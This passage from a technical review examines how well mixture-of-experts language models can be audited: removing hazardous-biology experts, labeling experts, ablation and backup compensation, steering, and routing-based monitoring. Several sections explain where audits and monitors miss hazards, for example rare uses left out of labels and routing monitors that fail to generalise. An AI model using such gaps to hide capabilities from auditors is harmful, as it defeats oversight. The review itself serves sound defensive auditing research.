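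Nobody has yet reported the equivalent test for EMO. Wang, Bhagia and Min kept the experts for a domain and removed the others, which shows that the kept experts are nearly sufficient for that domain. But the discarded experts might also be able to answer questions in it. The researchers suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts for gambling or hazardous biology, but they did not try it. Ablation has limits as a test, but its results for ordinary training are discouraging. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) found that only one of six expert families in a standard MoE model, the one for Arabic, was a clean module.

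Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge that models had already learned into new experts that could be removed. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. After removing the new experts, they applied a "cleanup", an existing unlearning method that disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

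| Model | Original | New experts removed | Cleanup of the original only | Removal and cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |

The relocation partly copied knowledge instead of moving it. Much of the knowledge remained in the old experts and shared layers, and the cleanup accounted for more than half of the total drop in score in all three models. The new experts also contain the knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, before any cleanup, removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely changed the score.

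Removal also affected neighboring subjects. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after removal and cleanup. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

Further training brought some of the knowledge back, even though the training data excluded the life sciences. The Qwen model scored 42.8% when Jin and colleagues removed the hazardous experts after this training, and 63.0% when they removed them before it. The second figure is more relevant to open models, since anyone who downloads one without those experts can only train what is left.

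## How accurately a component can be labeled

Jin and colleagues knew which experts should contain the hazardous knowledge because they had added those experts and chosen their training text. In a model trained the ordinary way, an auditor has to work out what each component does and write a label for it. The label should predict when the component acts, cover everything it does, and remain accurate on text that wasn't used to write the label.

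Precision measures how well a label predicts when a component is active, and recall measures how much of the component's activity the label accounts for. For a label that names a domain, such as "legal text", they are the same ratios as coverage and purity. Precision is the share of legal tokens on which the expert runs, and recall is the share of the expert's tokens that are legal. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), so a precision of 75% and a recall of 45% give a score of 0.56. If precision is low, an auditor using the label looks at the wrong expert. If recall is low, the expert does things the auditor doesn't know about. Neither ratio is a reliable guide to how well the label fits inputs unlike the sample. For example, the image expert that seemed to respond to deer turned out to respond to grainy textures when researchers tried a second set of photographs.

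### Thousands of experts or millions of neurons

Experts are attractive units because there are so few of them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 128 experts, and runs eight of those experts on each token. Herbst and colleagues give the size of each expert as 768 neurons. Multiplying these figures gives the totals:

| Component | Per layer | Whole model | Running on each token |
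|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Experts | 128 | 6,144 | 384 |
| Neurons in experts | 98,304 | 4,718,592 | 294,912 |

A person who spent one minute on each expert would finish in about 100 hours. At the same rate, the neurons would take nearly 79,000 hours, or about 39 years of full-time work. A newer model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has similar numbers of experts and neurons. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) lists 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts of 512 neurons, for a total of 10,240 routed experts and about 5.2 million neurons. Each layer also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

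Labeling whole experts saves this work only if one label can describe what hundreds of neurons do together. Zhou and colleagues found that an expert's most important neurons change from one domain to another, which suggests that one label is often not enough. Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models and that the router narrows their inputs further.

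### Finding a concept in a single neuron

Their evidence comes from sparse probing, which tests how many neurons a simple classifier needs in order to recognize a concept. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a neuron dedicated to that concept. If the classifier needs dozens, the model has spread the concept across them. Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones, using 58 concepts. Sixteen were parts of speech, 12 were elements of LaTeX documents such as subscripts, 20 were elements of computer code such as loops and comments, and 10 were simple properties of text such as containing a digit. For each concept, they used this procedure:

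1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without it.
2. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it. For a dense layer, keep them all.
3. Select the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. The values of k range from 1 to 64.
4. Train a linear classifier on these neurons with 75% of the tokens, and calculate its F1 score on the rest.
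5. Repeat this for every layer, and for every expert in an MoE model. Report the best result.

The MoE models did better in all four categories of concept, and their advantage was largest with a single neuron (k = 1). In that case, the best experts often had nearly perfect scores, while the dense models did poorly on some concepts. The dense models partly caught up as k increased.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters on each token, scored higher than the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Among the MoE models, scores tended to rise as routing became sparser. Mixtral, with the least sparse routing, beat the dense models but scored noticeably lower than the much sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend towards sparser models is also making them easier to interpret.

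### More chances to score well

The procedure has many more chances to find a good classifier in an MoE model than in a dense one. For each concept and each value of k, it can choose from 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but from only 36 layers in a dense model such as Qwen3-4B. Experts are also tested on fewer tokens. If routing is even, each Qwen3 expert receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and 78 of those are used for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

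Small tests and many attempts both make lucky results more likely. If every classifier guessed, the best of the 36 dense layers would be right about 53% of the time, and the best of the 6,144 experts about 71%. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove this advantage, but the procedure splits the tokens only into a training set and a test set. The comparison between MoE models has the same problem, because Mixtral has only 256 experts in total.

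Luck can't explain nearly perfect scores, but the filtering in step 2 might explain some of them. The sample contains equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept before filtering, but not necessarily afterwards. Suppose that 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are subscripts. A classifier that labels every token a subscript would have 90% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 score of 0.95. On the balanced sample used for a dense layer, it would score 0.67. In this example, the score is higher only because the router sends the expert mostly subscripts, and not because of anything the neuron does.

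Testing a neuron only on tokens routed to its expert is reasonable for learning what the neuron does, since it never acts on any others, but less so for an auditor who wants to find everything the model does with a concept. If an expert receives 30% of all subscripts, even a neuron inside it that detects subscripts perfectly misses the other 70%. A fairer comparison with dense models would test the chosen neuron on all tokens and count its activation as zero when its expert doesn't run.

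A high score also doesn't show that a neuron has only one use. The test for subscripts compares subscript tokens with other tokens in scientific papers, so it can't show whether the neuron also responds to something in cooking recipes. Most of the 58 concepts involve grammar or formatting that a simple rule can identify, so the results may not carry over to the concepts that auditors care about most, such as hazardous chemistry or deception.

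Experiments on much simpler networks, where the features are known in advance, also support the general idea. Chaudhari and colleagues found that small MoE models were consistently more monosemantic than dense ones with about the same accuracy. These models learned to reconstruct artificial data, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for large language models. Lasy and colleagues add that this research measured how experts represent features in their weights, not how the router chooses experts. An expert could therefore represent bruises and diodes separately and still need a label that mentions both.

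I think the probing result is good evidence that routing makes some concepts easier to find, but weak evidence about how much cleaner the neurons themselves are.

### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues then labeled all the experts in 14 layers of three models, nearly 1,100 in total. A language model wrote each label after reading 20 of the 40 snippets on which the expert's output was largest. The researchers tested each label by having a second language model judge which of 20 new snippets fitted it. Ten came from the rest of the expert's top 40, and ten were snippets on which other experts in the layer were active.

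Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest average, with many scores above 0.9. Scores for ERNIE were somewhat lower and more variable. The label for the expert that closes LaTeX brackets scored 1.0, and the label for the role-playing expert scored 0.82.

When labels failed, they were usually too narrow. In four of the five failures the researchers examined, the label described only part of what the expert did. For example, one label described an OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", because a few of the 20 snippets involved words like "defeat" and "prevail". The expert also predicts ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". The label had a precision of 100% but a recall of only 10%. A label for a Qwen3 expert mentioned philosophical, legal and logical propositions, apparently because its snippets included Murphy's law and a remark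 by Socrates. The expert responds to explanations and reasoning on any subject.

The instructions may contribute to this problem. They require the language model to find the common thread in all the examples and give a single hypothesis of 3 to 12 words. If an expert has several unrelated uses, its examples have no common thread, so the language model has to leave some uses out or invent a connection.

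High scores are also easier to get on this test than in an audit. Half of the test snippets are positive, so a label that fitted everything would score 0.67. More importantly, all the positive snippets come from the 40 strongest out of about 62,500. The test therefore shows that a label based on some of an expert's strongest outputs also fits other strong outputs, but not that it fits the expert's typical outputs.

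A further experiment tested labels on newly written text. For each of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, a language model used the expert's label to write 20 prompts, which the researchers checked by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, whose score it should raise. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers calculated how much the output of each expert in the layer raised the target's score, ignoring effects through later layers, and ranked the experts by that amount.

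In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. Ranking first is much stronger evidence. On prompts written for other experts, the labeled expert didn't run in 80% of cases, which is also unremarkable because the average OLMoE expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens. The experts did run consistently on the prompts written for them. This is the most informative result, because it shows that the labels identify some new text that an expert handles. But the prompts came from the labels, so they couldn't reveal any uses the labels had missed.

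Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by removing experts and testing unfamiliar kinds of text. They also warn that a short label can hide how an expert's role depends on the prompt or on other experts.

### Labels from the features that predict routing

Lasy and colleagues designed RouterInterp to describe all the main reasons why a token goes to an expert, even if they are unrelated. It has three steps:

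1. *Find predictive features.* For each expert, select the 45 sparse-autoencoder features that do most to raise its router score, using the same ranking as in the cluster counts.
2. *Collect examples.* For each feature, find passages in which the feature is active and the token goes to the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the token goes elsewhere.
3. *Write the explanation.* Give a language model both sets of passages, grouped by feature. Ask it to describe when the expert runs, merging similar patterns and keeping unrelated ones separate.

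The passages in which the expert doesn't run help make the description more specific. If a feature responds to opening brackets but the expert runs only on those that follow a function name, comparing the passages where the expert runs with those where it doesn't should reveal this. The resulting labels can combine very different things. One mentions both "spices and herbs" and instructions to C and C++ compilers.

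The test for these labels is closer to what an audit requires. For each expert, a different language model reads 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 of them, the highlighted tokens went to the expert, and in the other 85 the expert never ran. This is roughly the expert's usual share of tokens, and the 15 passages don't have to be ones on which its output was large. The table gives average F1 scores:

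| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the expert's strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp label | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row uses the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues. Its labels predicted when an OLMoE expert runs less well than a list of frequent tokens, and only slightly better than always predicting that the expert runs. The labels may still be right about where an expert's output is largest, but an auditor usually couldn't rely on them to predict when an OLMoE expert runs.

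Two simpler versions of RouterInterp show why grouping examples by feature helps. When the language model saw only frequent pairs of tokens, its labels for gpt-oss-20b were fairly narrow, with a precision of 39% and a recall of 59%. When it saw whole passages without the features, the labels were too broad, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 81%. Both versions had an F1 score of about 0.42. With the features, precision rose to 47% and recall was 64%.

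By these figures, if an expert handles 15 out of 100 passages, a typical RouterInterp label would correctly identify about ten of them. It would also wrongly select about 11 of the other 85, so more than half of the passages it selected would be mistakes.

Some information is lost when the features are put into words. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a linear classifier that used the features directly predicted an expert's tokens with an average F1 score of 0.73, while the written labels scored 0.46. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the classifier was tested on single tokens and the labels on passages. In layer 16, the labels scored higher than the classifier, with 0.52 compared to 0.44.

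Longer labels cover more but are harder to use. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 lengthened the average label by about 90 tokens and raised the average label's score by only about 0.03. People also disagree about what a label means. Two people who judged whether each of 150 passages fitted an expert's label agreed 81% of the time. The language model agreed with them 86% of the time, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human judge.

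### The cost of a better label

RouterInterp requires a sparse autoencoder, which Herbst and colleagues hoped to avoid by studying whole experts. Most of their experiments run on two consumer graphics cards if the models are small, according to jerryy33 in *MoE_analysis*, the code published with their study.

For small models, the extra computation is modest. Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders for four layers of OLMoE in about two hours on one data-center processor. For gpt-oss-20b, they used publicly available autoencoders. Each has 131,072 features, while the experts in the layer it describes have 92,160 neurons in total. The method still produces only 32 labels per layer, but it has to search through more features than there are neurons, and the number of neurons was already large enough to make using them impractical.

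The autoencoder's errors also carry over into the labels. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 19% of the variation in the hidden states, and its features predicted routing less well than the hidden state's largest raw entries did.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that the set of experts that run together, or a token's path through the layers, might be easier to interpret than any single expert. But a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts. Unless a small number of sets handle most of the text, interpreting sets would lose the main advantage of experts, which is that there are few enough to examine.

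### A rare use that the label leaves out

The OLMoE expert whose label mentions only abbreviations also responds to drive letters in file paths and to the beginnings of web addresses. In the test, its label fitted three of the ten positive snippets. An auditor who wanted to know which components are active when an AI agent opens files or visits websites might search the labels for mentions of files or websites and miss this expert.

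The test exposed these uses because they were among the expert's strongest, but it could miss a rarer or weaker one. Suppose the same expert also helped complete the names of nerve agents, with outputs of moderate size, on 200 of the 250,000 tokens it processed. None of those tokens would appear in its 40 strongest snippets. Since both the label and its test come from those snippets, a label that left out nerve agents could still get a perfect score.

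RouterInterp would probably miss this use too. It ranks features by their average contribution over all of an expert's tokens, and a feature that matters for only 0.08% of them would have a low average. The test probably wouldn't reveal the omission. If each positive passage contained one of the expert's tokens, 15 random passages would have about a 1% chance of mentioning a nerve agent. A 95% chance would require about 3,700 passages.

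An auditor who suspects a particular hazard, such as nerve agents, can run text about it through the model and check which experts process that text, regardless of how those experts are labeled. But this works only for hazards the auditor thinks to test, and it doesn't show whether the model needs those experts in order to write about the hazard.

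## What removing or tracking a component shows

Ablation can test whether a model needs the experts that process a kind of text. If an expert handles chemistry, removing it should make the model worse at chemistry but leave its knowledge of history intact. It should also harm chemistry more than removing another expert that runs equally often. The result can still mislead, because general damage may be mistaken for a specific loss of chemistry, or other components may compensate for the missing expert and make it seem unnecessary.

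### General damage that looks like a lost subject

Zhou and colleagues ran part of this test on the six models whose neurons they had ranked by importance for each kind of text. They removed the top 10% of neurons for a domain, then tested the model in that domain. Without its top code neurons, no model solved more than 0.4% of the problems in either of two programming tests. The intact Qwen3-30B-A3B had solved 87% and 88%. Removing a random 10% of the neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points, and it did less damage than removing the domain's top neurons in 94 of 96 comparisons.

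The choice of neurons clearly matters. But the researchers tested each altered model only in the domain whose neurons they had removed, and many of those neurons are also used by other domains. Removing the neurons used for programming, for example, might also have left a model unable to write a letter.

Removing neurons also lowers scores on some tests more than others. When Qwen3-30B-A3B lost a random 25% of its neurons, its scores on programming tests and a mathematics test fell below 1%. On four tests of Chinese knowledge and everyday reasoning, it scored only 9 to 13 points lower than a version without its least important 25%. This is probably because a program or a long calculation fails after one mistake, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires picking an option. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the random neurons had specialized in code and mathematics.

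Removing neurons can even raise a score for the wrong reason. Qwen1.5-MoE's score on a test about medical research rose from 14.6% to 46.4% after its top neurons for medical exam questions were removed. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The altered model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%.

A few experts are important for many kinds of input. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the same few experts stand out on English prose, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code. Removing them from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 caused repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. Someone who removed these experts and tested only mathematics could easily conclude that they specialize in mathematics.

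### Components that make up for one another

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer compensated. The experimenters were surprised that this also happened in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and could teach a network to cope with missing parts.

Removing a component can be a misleading test of what it does, because other components may compensate. For example, when GPT-2 is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary", and three attention heads help it do so. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three only reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the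 separate removals added together.

A backup may do almost nothing in the intact model, so it can look like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore look for heads that become more important once the main ones are gone:

1. Remove a candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the predictions change.
2. Remove the three main heads. Then remove the candidate too, and measure the additional change.
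3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed. It requires knowing the main heads in advance and running two evaluations for each candidate. For the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, that would be about 12,300 evaluations for every set of experts an auditor suspects.

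### Why specialized units may have backups

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that specialization itself can lead to compensation. Consider a passage that mentions a judge in one sentence and cites a statute in another. Either sentence suggests that the passage is about law, which helps to predict the next legal term. The argument has three steps:

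1. Separate parts of a text give evidence about the same overall theme. A model can infer the theme by adding up the evidence from each part.
2. If learning to use one part barely changes the parameters that handle another, training favors separate units for separate parts.
3. Each additional piece of evidence raises the score of the correct word by less than the one before. When one unit is missing, the others therefore make more difference.

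Suppose the score is log₂(1 + e), where e is the total evidence, and two units each supply 1. With both units, the score is 1.58. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.58, but then removing the other lowers it by 1. Removing one unit while the other is present therefore makes it look less important than it is.

Rohweder and colleagues go further, stating a theorem that removing one unit never lowers the average score. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee this, and in the example the average score falls.

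The argument was tested on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. The segments of each sequence shared a theme in one version of the data but not in the other. Heads compensated for one another almost only when the segments shared a theme, although the gradients for different heads were about equally separate in both versions. In a larger experiment, a model trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure showed more compensation than OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on ordinary text. A model trained on sequences without such structure showed none.

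These results are good evidence that the structure of the data affects compensation. They are weaker evidence that specialized units are the ones with backups, because the researchers did not measure which part of the evidence each head used. If the argument is right, ablation probably understates a component's role most often in subjects with many overlapping clues, such as law.

### Compensation without a reaction

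It is tempting to imagine a backup switching on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They studied four dense models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much later units contributed to the correct answer, and found that the contribution usually followed a straight line:

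E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a unit has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. Normally it contributes −2, which pushes against the correct answer. When the core signal disappears, the unit contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases, though an observer might think a backup had taken over. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

The researchers tested 81 later units. Of these, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The researchers had chosen units whose outputs favor or suppress words about truth, so the proportion may not hold for other units. They also tested ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names, and seven followed the rule, all as counterweights.

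The amount of compensation found therefore depends on how the neuron is removed. Experimenters may set it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and each choice corresponds to a different λ. In the example, using the value from a statement with the opposite answer would make λ equal to −1, and the counterweight would contribute +4 instead of +1.

### Experts that can replace one another

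MoE models may have another source of backups, because their experts overlap. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, calculated each expert's average output in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In every layer, the effective number of independent directions among these averages was at most about 65% of the number of experts. This suggests that some experts can replace others but doesn't prove it, because experts with similar average outputs may still respond differently to particular tokens.

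Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested replacement more directly in OLMoE. For one token in one layer, they removed the seven experts with the highest router weights out of the eight that were active. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, this raised the average prediction loss by at most 0.083, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, or about 54% in perplexity. The model may still need the removed experts, since they remained available for all other tokens.

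Routing records did not reliably predict which experts mattered. In three models, Engmann and colleagues compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts active on a token. They ranked the experts separately by how often they ran, by their average router weight and by two measures of their activity. None of the 60 combinations of ranking and layer showed a reliable difference. The router's weight for the specific token predicted the effect of removal, but only weakly and only in OLMoE's last layer.

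A model can still recall a fact after the experts that seem to hold it are switched off. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds experts for single facts by comparing the languages in which a model answers a question correctly with those in which it answers incorrectly. Switching those experts off left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Ablation was much less effective for questions that the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, possibly because the model stores widely accessible knowledge more redundantly.

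### Steering toward an expert and blocking it

An experimenter can also make a model use an expert more, instead of removing it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* compares the two in models with eight layers of 1,024 very small experts. The router gives each token and each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. The experimenters steered the model by moving the token's position toward a chosen expert, and blocked an expert by preventing the router from selecting it. The table shows how the probability of words in the expert's category changed on prompts related to that category.

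| Category | Steering toward an expert | Blocking an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% |
| Geography | +41% | −23.2% |
| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% |
| Linking words, such as "Moreover" | +7% | −0.4% |

Blocking experts had a clear effect in only two categories. It changed almost nothing for numbers and linking words, because the experts for those categories rarely ran on the test prompts. So an expert that can push a model towards numbers is not necessarily one the model normally uses for numbers.

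Blocking a random expert had no effect in any category, but this is a weak comparison. Only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on each token, so a random expert would seldom have run anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would have been a better test. Replacing the output vector of a geography expert gave more convincing evidence, as it lowered the probability of geographic words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change it on others.

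Steering also worked in a model with an ordinary linear router, where it raised the probability of geographic words by 293%. In the corresponding test of the geometric router, it raised the probability of time words by 107%. Because the word categories differ, these figures can't be used to judge which router is easier to steer. The geometric router's advantage is that an auditor can find an expert by its position, without first running sample text through the model to see which experts respond, as a linear router requires.

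These models have at most 84 million parameters. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, steered Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a linear router and much larger experts. They used Chinese religious words to choose one expert in each of 16 middle layers, then raised those experts' router scores on English prompts. This made English religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did, but their total probability was still only 0.8%, and the model's text hardly changed. But promoting experts associated with the colon in clock times raised the share of digits in the model's output from 9% to 79%, probably because each digit made another more likely.

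Steering also gives an expert more influence than it normally has. The promoted experts received about 96% of the router's weight, compared with about 42% for a top-ranked expert in normal use. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight of the religion experts to an equal share of one eighth, the effect of steering disappeared.

They then removed a single religion expert from one layer on prompts where the model had selected it. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparison expert, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Although steering showed that these experts can influence the model's predictions, this test did not show that the model depends on the one removed. Other experts may have compensated, and the researchers did not remove the religion experts from every layer at once.

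### Following the experts while a model works

Without changing the model, an auditor can record which experts run and look for patterns associated with a subject or a hazard. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three reasons why such records are hard to interpret.

Routing on a prompt does not predict routing during the answer. The researchers gave Ling-mini pairs of requests that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain or the language in which to solve a mathematics problem. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. As it wrote the answers, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Monitoring only the prompts would not have revealed which pairs would diverge.

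Unrelated prompts can use nearly the same experts in deep layers, as a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon did in gpt-oss-20b. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph, raised prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on text that included answers. An ablation test that used only prompts would have wrongly suggested that the other 20 experts were unnecessary. This pattern may be peculiar to gpt-oss-20b, which begins its answers with the same few tokens whatever the question. ERNIE did not show a comparable pattern.

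The third difficulty is that routing depends heavily on which model wrote the text. The researchers ran solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 different models through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. When two models had solved the same problem, the lists overlapped by about 60%, no more than when one model had solved two different problems. (Two lists of 20 experts with a 60% overlap would share 15 of the 25 experts that appear on either list.) A monitor based on one model's solutions might therefore fail to recognize the same mathematics in another's.

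Routing records may be more useful for detecting unusual input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that shuffling or reversing the tokens in 16 passages of web text lowered, on average, the highest probability that the router gave to any expert. Scrambled text is easy to recognize without a router, though, and they did not test subtler cases, such as a disguised request for dangerous information.

### A review limited to a domain's own neurons

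The results of Zhou and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much an auditor would miss by inspecting only the most specialized parts of a model. Suppose an auditor who wants to know how a model handles medical text looks only at important neurons that are exclusive to such text, and only in the experts where those neurons are concentrated.

The review's coverage is the exclusive share of a group's important neurons, multiplied by the share of those that these enriched experts hold. Multiplying the two lowest and the two highest figures from the six models gives a range of about 18% to 33%. But those extremes come from different models, and multiplying the averages for each model gives a slightly narrower range:

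| Model | Important neurons that are exclusive | Share of those in enriched experts | Important neurons covered by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38% | 83% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35% | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35% | 83% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34% | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 40% | 66% | 26% |
| OLMoE | 28% | 72% | 20% |

The review would cover about 32 of every 100 important neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It would miss 6 exclusive neurons in other experts and 62 that are also important for at least one other group of text. The missed neurons might include ones for calculating doses, if the model also uses them for mathematics problems.

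The auditor could improve on this by combining formats, because a neuron that is important for both ordinary medical text and medical exam questions does not count as exclusive to either. In five of the six models, these two groups shared more neurons than any other pair, with an overlap of 41% to 52%. Inspecting all the neurons in the enriched experts would also reveal some of the shared ones, although the published figures don't show how many.

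It is also unclear how much a skill depends on the exclusive neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed a domain's top neurons, including the shared ones, so the collapse in programming scores doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the exclusive neurons that this review would find.
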